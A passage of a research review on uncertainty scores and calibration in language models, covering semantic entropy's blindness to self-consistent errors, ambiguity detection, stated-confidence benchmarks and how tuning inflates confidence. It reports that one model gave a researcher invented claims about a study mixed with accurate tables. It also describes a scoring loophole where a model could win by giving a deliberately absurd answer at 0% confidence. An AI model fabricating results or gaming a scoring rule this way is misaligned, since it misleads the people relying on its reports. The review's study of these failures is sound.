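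### Should a score report what the model believes?

Some would say that a low uncertainty score for "Sydney" is correct, because the score should measure the model's confidence, even if bad training data have made it confident in a falsehood. On this view, the fault lies in the training. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between confidence and correctness but argue that a score used for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge scores by this standard whenever they compute AUROC against correctness labels.

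That reply is convincing for hallucination detection, because a user wants to know whether the answer is true. The defence is also weak when the prompt steers the model to a different answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered "polar bear" six times out of six with one prompt and "Arctic fox" with another, so neither answer can be treated as its settled belief. A score computed from one prompt measures only how the model responds to that prompt.

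### Is agreement a good enough guide?

Another objection is that scores based on agreement often achieve a good AUROC in practice, even if agreement may differ from truth. Chen and colleagues reply that these averages mostly reflect errors where the model's answers vary, and that agreement fails on the stable errors that matter most.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide a direct test. They took 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 in addition to the model's most probable answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. They then tested the scores on equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors, each mixed with right answers. These are averages over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ:

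| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all the samples for a wrong answer agree, its entropy is zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy. The AUROC on the same samples can therefore be at most 0.5, which it reaches when the right answers also have zero entropy. A few individual results are slightly higher, presumably because the two calculations differed in some detail. The other rows are more informative, because those scores don't have to fail by definition. Token probability nearly fails, while P(True) and the probes can still distinguish wrong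 answers from right ones to some extent. A later section discusses how far probes can be trusted on new subjects.

A method can have a good overall AUROC despite this failure, because the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by the number of errors of that kind. Suppose a model makes 300 inconsistent and 60 self-consistent errors on a test. With the averages above, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.81, which looks respectable, although it is useless for detecting the self-consistent errors, a sixth of the total.

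Agreement therefore works well enough for reducing the number of errors, but it is a poor reason to trust the answers that remain. To test a score on confident errors, Chen and colleagues propose measuring how many errors it catches while flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This measure is badly suited to the purpose because it counts the errors with the highest uncertainty scores, and confident errors have the lowest. A more useful measure would be the number of errors among the answers that a score ranks as most certain.

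### Will larger models solve the problem?

Larger models make fewer errors, and some studies have found them better calibrated. Chen and colleagues respond that training on human preferences pulls a model's probabilities away from the true frequencies and rewards an authoritative tone.

Tan and colleagues found support for this doubt when they counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. In the example above, a larger model might make 60 inconsistent errors instead of 300 and still make 60 self-consistent ones. It would be wrong a third as often, but the AUROC of semantic entropy would fall from 0.81 to 0.67 because the score couldn't detect half of the remaining errors.

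Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B made its errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more. Instruction tuning raised certainty more clearly. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold that works for a base model could therefore let through many more errors after instruction tuning.

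All these models date from 2024, and the largest is far from the 2026 frontier. Increasing model size to 72 billion parameters didn't remove stable errors on two sets of short factual questions, but we can't tell from these results how later kinds of training have affected such errors.

### Does "clustering" describe P(True)?

P(True) is the hardest case for Chen and colleagues because, in its simplest form, it is computed from a single answer without comparing it with others. They acknowledge that it works differently from semantic entropy. They argue that the model's internal representations separate answers into regions of high and low belief, and that P(True) indicates which region an answer falls in. They support this with a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's internal states, in which answers with high and low P(True) form separate groups.

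The plot proves little because the model computes the probability of the word "True" from its internal state, so states that lead to high and low probabilities have to differ somehow. A classifier trained on correctness labels would also produce separate groups, but Chen and colleagues exempt such classifiers from their criticism. If every system that maps inputs to high and low scores counts as clustering, describing a system as clustering doesn't identify a fault in it.

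The results on self-consistent errors support the same conclusion. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.66 on them, so it contains some information about truth that the agreement between samples lacks. For instance, a model trained on enough text about Canberra may assign a low probability to "Sydney" being correct, even if it never produces "Canberra" itself. But an AUROC of 0.66 is weak, and Qwen2.5-14B reached only 0.53 on SciQ. The broader criticism also still applies, because the model is judging its own answer.

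A different model can sometimes provide an independent check. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If most such errors came from misconceptions that are common in training text, the two models would probably share more of them. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using a different model, because Llama-3.1-70B is five times larger and probably knows more of the answers. If both models have learned the same falsehood, their agreement would make it look even more certain.

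## Why do correct answers sometimes look uncertain?

If ten people ask a language model to name a city in France, four might get Paris, three Lyon, two Marseille and one Nice. All ten answers are right, but they have four different meanings, so their discrete semantic entropy is 1.28 nats. The ten answers about sotorasib in the second section had an entropy of only 0.90 nats, although four of them were wrong. A detector with a threshold of 1 nat would therefore flag the correct answers about cities but miss the wrong ones about sotorasib. Sequence probability has the same problem. If a model divides its probability equally among N right answers, each gets 1/N and looks less certain as N grows.

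A question that leaves something out can instead make a wrong answer look certain. "When did The Office end?" could mean the American series or the British original. A model that always answers for the American series will give 2013 every time, so its semantic entropy will be zero. A user who meant the British series then gets a wrong date with no warning. Researchers usually classify the uncertainty from both kinds of question as aleatoric, but only the second kind gives the user something to clarify.

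### Knowledge and ignorance can look the same

Suppose a model is asked to name one of the two main sides in the English Civil War, and it answers "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. A second model is asked which side Oliver Cromwell fought on, and it gives the same two answers equally often because it hasn't learned which is correct. Both answer distributions have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the first model is never wrong and the second is wrong half the time. Any score computed only from the answer probabilities must be the same for both.

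Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove this in general. They assume that each question has a reference distribution p\*, which describes how probability should divide among the possible answers, and compare it with the model's distribution p:

cross-entropy of p\* and p = entropy of p\* + KL(p\* ‖ p).

The entropy of p\* is the aleatoric part. Tomov and colleagues define the last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ p\* ln(p\*/p), as the epistemic part. It is zero only if the model's distribution p matches the reference p\*. For the first Civil War question, p\* is 50–50 and the divergence is zero. For the second, p\* gives Parliament 100% and the divergence is 0.69.

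For any distribution p over K answers, the proof constructs two reference distributions. One is p itself, which makes the divergence zero. The other puts all the probability on the answer that is least likely under p. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K under p, so the divergence is at least ln K. Both references are compatible with the same p, so no function of p can determine which one applies. The proof does not cover scores that also use the question. A person who reads "Which side did Cromwell fight on?" can see that it has only one right answer, and a program might learn to do the same.

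Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. If two models are each certain of a different answer, their uncertainty is purely epistemic under the textbook decomposition from the first section. But if they were asked to name a side in the Civil War, and one answers "Union" and the other "Confederacy", their averaged prediction is 50–50, which is exactly right.

When a question has only one right answer, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a high epistemic part, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much to any answer, including the right one. Low entropy suggests a low epistemic part only if the model is usually right, and even then some confident answers can be wrong. This explains why agreement between samples works well on trivia questions.

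### Tests with reference distributions

To test the scores on questions with several answers, Tomov and colleagues built a reference distribution for each question by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key words. They used a second model to check that the passages state the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, or 67% and 33%. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

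The table shows how well four scores ranked questions by their epistemic uncertainty. The measure works like AUROC, but it compares the scores with KL divergences instead of right-or-wrong labels. The figures are averages over three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The last row uses the three models together.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
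|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

On the questions with the highest aleatoric uncertainty, many scores did worse than chance. That makes sense, because varied answers to such a question can mean that the model knows several correct ones. *MAQA* (2024), the source of the smaller dataset, had earlier found that AUROC also fell more on questions with several answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions.

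These results are weaker evidence about finding errors than they seem. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but the epistemic part of its uncertainty is very large because it gives "Anna" almost no probability. In an example from the same paper, a patient asks which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes. A model that recommends each drug as often as Wikipedia mentions it doesn't help that patient. Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions in another large collection of text, but they concede that nobody has shown that models would approach these frequencies with unlimited training data.

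*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the events its questions are about, so the reference probabilities don't have to be estimated. In one simulation, a program decides whether to accept a scientific paper from eight quality factors and a random adjustment. It then writes a memo that omits some of this information, so the same memo can describe both accepted and rejected papers. The program can calculate the exact probability of acceptance given the memo, which is 86% in one case. A model that reports 86% is as confident as that memo justifies, but if it predicts acceptance, it will still be wrong for about one in seven such papers.

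One test gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and measured the KL divergence between the exact and the reported probabilities. Reporting 55% when the exact probability is 24% gives a divergence of about 0.2. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on a simulation of companies defaulting on their debts. More examples didn't always help. On peer review, going from no examples to 50 reduced the divergence of Jev, a model built for decisions of this kind, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411.

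Dai and colleagues also used the exact probabilities to check a measure of calibration within subgroups, such as theoretical papers. The estimated error was above zero even for the true probabilities, because the measure takes absolute values, so chance deviations can't cancel out. A small measured calibration error on a limited test set may therefore be due to chance alone.

The simulated papers also show that "aleatoric" uncertainty covers two different situations. A model asked to name a French city has many right answers to choose from, but its prediction about a paper can be wrong however much it knows. Even perfectly separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would not let a detector distinguish these cases.

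### One question in three forms

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 scores against right-or-wrong labels. They prepared 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 rewrote and people checked. The first question in each set has one right answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third is the first with essential details removed. One of their examples of the second type asks for the name of a side in the Civil War. The first and third questions in that set might be "Which side did Oliver Cromwell fight on?" and "Which side did he fight on?"

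GPT-5 also labelled the answers. For the third form, it counted a request for clarification as right and any attempt to answer as wrong. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios (0 is random, 1 is perfect), averaged over GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions | All three forms |
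|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Every uncertainty score did worse on questions with several right answers, although the models answered them about as accurately as questions with only one. But semantic entropy kept almost three quarters of its value, a much smaller loss than the near-chance results on MAQA\* suggest. The difference probably comes from how the scores were evaluated. When a model doesn't know any of the valid answers, its samples may be even more scattered than when it knows several, so the score can still detect some errors.

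Stated confidence fell the most. This is surprising, because a model could be sure that Lyon is a French city whatever else it might have answered. The drop depended heavily on the model and was small for GPT-4.1 but very large for Llama-3.3-70B.

On the underspecified questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it, and these answers had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers. The labels are strict, since an answer counts as wrong even if it happens to match what the user meant. Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, which might identify the missing detail before they answer.

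### Detecting ambiguity first

A system could try to recognise ambiguous questions and read the uncertainty score differently for them. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, built such a system. They trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for the rest. A third network estimates the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and the system combines the two predictions:

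predicted error = (1 − a) × prediction for clear questions + a × prediction for ambiguous questions.

A simpler version of the method adjusts a single error prediction up or down according to an ambiguity network's probability. For example, both 256 and 21 were acceptable answers to how many levels Pac-Man has. Semantic entropy alone led to a predicted error of 74%, which the simpler version reduced to about zero. Yet the ambiguity network barely distinguished this question, at 0.53, from one about the number of lines in a sonnet, at 0.44.

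The table shows prediction–rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B with the two-network version. The last column uses the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of the estimate of a.

| Dataset and score | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, six scores together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
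| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, six scores together | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The predicted ambiguity labels often help more than the real ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability contains more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but the results for iterative prompting suggest another. Iterative prompting measures how far a model's answers depend on earlier answers placed in the prompt. The real labels did not improve its result, while the predicted ones nearly tripled it. The network that predicts ambiguity can apparently use information that a single score lacks, such as the language model's internal representations, and some of that information may indicate that a question is difficult whether or not it is ambiguous.

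The rows with all six scores are a fairer test, because the system already has most of that information there. Knowing which questions are ambiguous adds only 0.02 on AmbigQA and practically nothing on TriviaQA. Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions they report results on. The network that predicts ambiguity is also fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA, where another language model supplied the labels.

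In a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, the ambiguity labels raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.97. This increase comes from the grading, which counts both "yes" and "no" as right when the evidence conflicts, so the labels identify questions the model can't get wrong.

### Asking what the user meant

When a question is underspecified, the more natural remedy is to ask the user for the missing details. Goloburda and colleagues made their underspecified questions by removing details from questions with a single answer, so a user who supplies those details restores the kind of question on which the scores work best. The system still has to decide when to ask, since asking every time would annoy people whose questions were clear.

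Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, try to measure how much a clarification would help. A language model writes several possible readings of the question, and several models (or versions of one) answer each reading. The total entropy then splits into three parts:

total = average entropy within a reading + differences between readings + differences between models.

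If the two readings of the question about The Office are equally likely and the models know both dates, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it between readings. Asking which series the user means would remove it. The Civil War question also has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, but all of it is within a single reading, so a clarifying question would not help. Vashurin and colleagues treat uncertainty within a reading as a risk that only withholding the answer can avoid. That is sensible for a forecast about a scientific paper, but not for a question with two right answers.

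They tested whether the middle part identifies underspecified questions. On 1,000 pairs of questions, where one question in each pair had information removed, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for the total entropy of ordinary answers. Missing details evidently raise entropy, though perhaps less than missing knowledge does. On AmbigQA, the middle part's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.67, but the total entropy was no better than chance.

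Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are unnecessary for detecting ambiguity and can mislead. A model that knows only the American date may give it for both series, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which makes the question look more ambiguous than it is. They group the readings by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, much as semantic entropy does with answers. Averaged over three benchmarks and up to three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.609 to 0.633 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. With Sonnet on AmbigQA, both approaches reached about 0.72.

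Nahum and colleagues also used the scores on AmbigQA to decide when to ask the user for clarification. Their method gave the most accurate final answers, but only by a modest margin. At an AUROC of 0.72, a detector would rate a clear question as more ambiguous than an ambiguous one more than a quarter of the time, so a system using it would often ask unnecessarily or guess when it should have asked.

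## Do the newest models know when they are wrong?

For a closed model whose token probabilities are unavailable, the easiest uncertainty score to get is stated confidence, the number or verbal hedge that the model gives. Chatbot users usually have no other way to judge how uncertain the model is.

According to *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. Later work found that models' stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models.

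### Hedges, numbers and token probabilities

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three uncertainty scores on 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked for brief reasoning, a numerical uncertainty and hedges such as "probably" or "might". The first score was the numerical uncertainty the model gave. The second was a number that another model assigned to the response based on its hedges. The third was the average token probability of the response.

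The hedges had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the other two scores. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. GPT-4.1 was badly calibrated even though it was more accurate than the better-calibrated Qwen3-235B. The scores worked better on subjects that need reasoning, such as mathematics, than on law and history, where the model has to recall facts.

The advantage of hedges over token probability may be smaller than it looks. Token probability was averaged over the whole response, which can obscure the one token that picks the option, so the comparison used a weak version of it. The judge model also assigned high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions or contained no hedges. Many of those responses were wrong, which raised the AUROC of small models even though the models had expressed no doubt. A simple format check would have caught the same errors.

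Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used human ratings to turn hedges into probabilities. They collected 115 expressions with an average of 336 ratings each, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions in their answers. On this human scale, the hedges had an AUROC clearly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but GPT-4o's fell below chance on school arithmetic. Entropy from token probabilities often did better. The models also tended to use words like "possible" when they were less uncertain than a person using the same words would be, so a reader who takes them in their usual sense will misjudge the risk even if the hedges rank the answers well.

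### Two hundred questions for 15 models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench, a test of 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups. The groups cover spatial puzzles, multi-step calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. Fifteen closed models each answered every question three times and gave a probability that the answer was right.

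Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score a model would have had if it had stated its own average accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one fixed confidence |
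|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column is a fairer standard than the guesser's 0.1875, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but has a worse Brier score, 0.24. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five models that failed to beat the guesser, but its stated confidence was still informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence in every answer. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score. Stated confidence improved Opus 4.6's Brier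 score by 0.079 over a fixed number and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 0.040, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made up the difference by getting more answers right.

The mixture of questions probably makes the models look better than they are. The unknowable questions are easy to recognise, and the models mostly stated about 25% confidence on them, so part of their success comes from telling a question about a kiosk from a calculation. A chatbot that only answers questions about drugs would not have this advantage. Even on the unknowable questions, the stated 25% was too low, because the models were right far more often than one time in four.

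The human baseline comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The two best models beat this person by 0.002, which is less than their scores varied between runs, so this is weak evidence of how the models compare with people in general.

Within each family, the larger model had the better Brier score, but newer models weren't always better calibrated. Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, did worst of all.

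### Hard tests and easy tests

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, following an analysis plan registered in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test and when judging whether a given answer was a hallucination. On school science questions and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

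Psychologists have long known that people, too, are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A simple explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. A model that states about 88% confidence on every question will look overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right.

Michael and colleagues tested this with questions whose true probabilities they could calculate. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model guessed the age at death and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real chance from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average, but the real chance was just under 10%. Over all the ranges, the five reasoning models had a mean expected calibration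 error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

An overconfidence figure therefore depends on both the model and the test. To know how far to trust a model's stated 90% confidence, a developer needs to test it on questions about as hard as the ones users will ask.

### Agents that search documents

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six companies as agents, meaning that they searched a folder of files with software tools before answering. He wrote 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents and ran each one three times. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in one condition and the full collection in the other. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

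When given only the needed documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. When the evidence was buried, Fable 5's answers in that range averaged 93.5% confidence, and 88.9% were right. But Fable 5 was well calibrated only when it stated 90% or more. When it stated between 80% and 89%, it was right about 65% of the time in both conditions. Grouping the answers by Sánchez's four confidence ranges gives an ECE on buried evidence of 0.10 for Fable 5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

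The same study included an easier test on reading charts, where both models got 97.1% right. Their average stated confidence was 97.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89.3% for Fable 5. On this test alone, GPT-5.6 Sol looks better calibrated, but it also stated about 98% on the harder test.

Suppose an analyst checks every answer with a stated confidence below 90%. Sánchez's figures for buried evidence show how many errors this would catch:

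| Model | Answers to check | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47 of 123 | 27 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37 of 122 | 16 | 7 |
| Fable 5 | 37 of 118 | 14 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 114 | 10 | 21 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 22 of 123 | 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 123 | 4 | 22 |

Checking 38% of Qwen3.8-Max's answers would find 84% of its errors, which is a useful reduction in work. Using the same threshold for GPT-5.6 Sol would find 15% of its errors. A threshold between 98% and 99% might work better for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the available figures are grouped into ranges, so we can't tell.

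The grading software marked some right answers as errors because it looked for listed forms of the answer, so it could reject "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". In the original scoring, the models had stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about 50%, so the models are probably less overconfident than the figures above suggest, but still overconfident. Three runs of the same question also tend to succeed or fail together, and Sánchez declines to rank the models. Fable 5's lower numbers may partly reflect an outside cue, because it gave 55% of its answers on buried evidence after its search budget had run out.

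Sánchez also reports that, while he was working on the paper, Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results along with three invented claims about the study's design, all in the same tone. He found the invented claims by questioning inconsistencies and checking the files. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but a single confidence score for the whole response could not have shown which parts were invented.

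### Before and after an attempt

Software that sends hard questions to a stronger model would ideally get a confidence estimate before anyone pays for an answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chance of solving a problem before they tried it, then showed them their own answer and asked again.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
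|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Confidence estimates were usually better when the models gave them after answering. Before Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried the mathematics problems, its confidence didn't predict which ones it would solve, but afterwards it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On logic puzzles, its confidence became less accurate after the attempt, perhaps because a worked solution looks convincing even when it is wrong. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. On trivia, the closest of the three tasks to a factuality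 check, even the scores after answering reached only 0.61 and 0.70.

Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language with relatively little training text, and calibration hardly changed. It was much worse on 201 new questions about local events reported mainly in Marathi news. The models could evidently express their confidence in Marathi, but they did not lower it enough when they lacked local knowledge.

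Forecasts before an attempt can be much further off when the task is research. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. It gave each a probability, and the same model family then worked on them until the start of September. The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight had already been solved, two were solvable on a technicality because their statements lacked a condition, and three had no clear true-or-false form.

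On the remaining 87, the model's mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
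| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems than as probabilities. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% contained four of the nine solutions, more than a random choice of 17 would be expected to contain. But there were only nine solutions, and some used the same argument on linked problems. Even if the solutions were independent, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.1.

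These numbers are forecasts of what the model could achieve on problems nobody had solved, not a measure of how often it confidently states falsehoods. For 75 of the original 100 problems, only partial progress is claimed in the final record. A model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick ones where it has overestimated its chances, so the gap might be smaller on problems someone else chose.

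### What training does to confidence

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this stage on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to each option's letter. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Putting the question in the chat format that the public uses added another 0.027. For Qwen3-4B, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

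Tao and colleagues found the opposite in the same Qwen3 family, where tuned models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models on all three scores. Much of the conflict may come from which answers each study scored. Tao and colleagues scored only the answer each model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options. A tuned model that endorses any answer presented as its own will do badly when all four options are scored but may do well when only its chosen answer is.

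Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found direct evidence of that tendency by showing each tuned model the same answer in two ways, as its own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message, which a developer can do without retraining the model, reduced the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. However, lowering all of an overconfident model's percentages can reduce ECE, so this gain doesn't show that the method is any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

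Preference training is one likely cause of the overconfidence. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained on these scores learns to sound confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found that preference training can concentrate probability on one preferred answer at the expense of others that may be correct.

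Grading can have the same effect. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in research from OpenAI, argue that common training and evaluation methods reward guessing (summarised in BrainAI Pro's *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). Many tests count only the share of right answers, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%.

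A penalty of this kind teaches a model when to answer, but not what number to state. The Brier score can do that, because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest probability gives the best expected result. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is lowest at c = p. A developer can't use the Brier score as the only reward, though. A model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating 0%. Adding one point for a right answer removes that loophole. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model gains most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. This works only as far as the training questions resemble later ones and the grading is correct.

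The effect of training models to reason at length is less clear. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. On ConfidenceBench, where lower scores are better, GPT-5 improved from 0.141 with low reasoning to 0.117 with standard reasoning, but scored 0.121 with more. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test made of unanswerable questions, which found that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining to answer. Reasoning may help a model assess answers it can work out, but also make it more likely to answer questions that have no answer.

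Anthropic reports that its newer model, Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, at least half of the additional answers were wrong. Answering more often is therefore not evidence that the newer model has more factual knowledge.

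OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the company's measure, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web (2026). The drop could come from better knowledge, more abstentions or both, and the rate doesn't measure how confident Astra is in its remaining wrong answers. If it stated 98% confidence in those as well as in its correct answers, its stated confidence would not help users find the errors.

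## Can uncertainty find the false claims in a long text?

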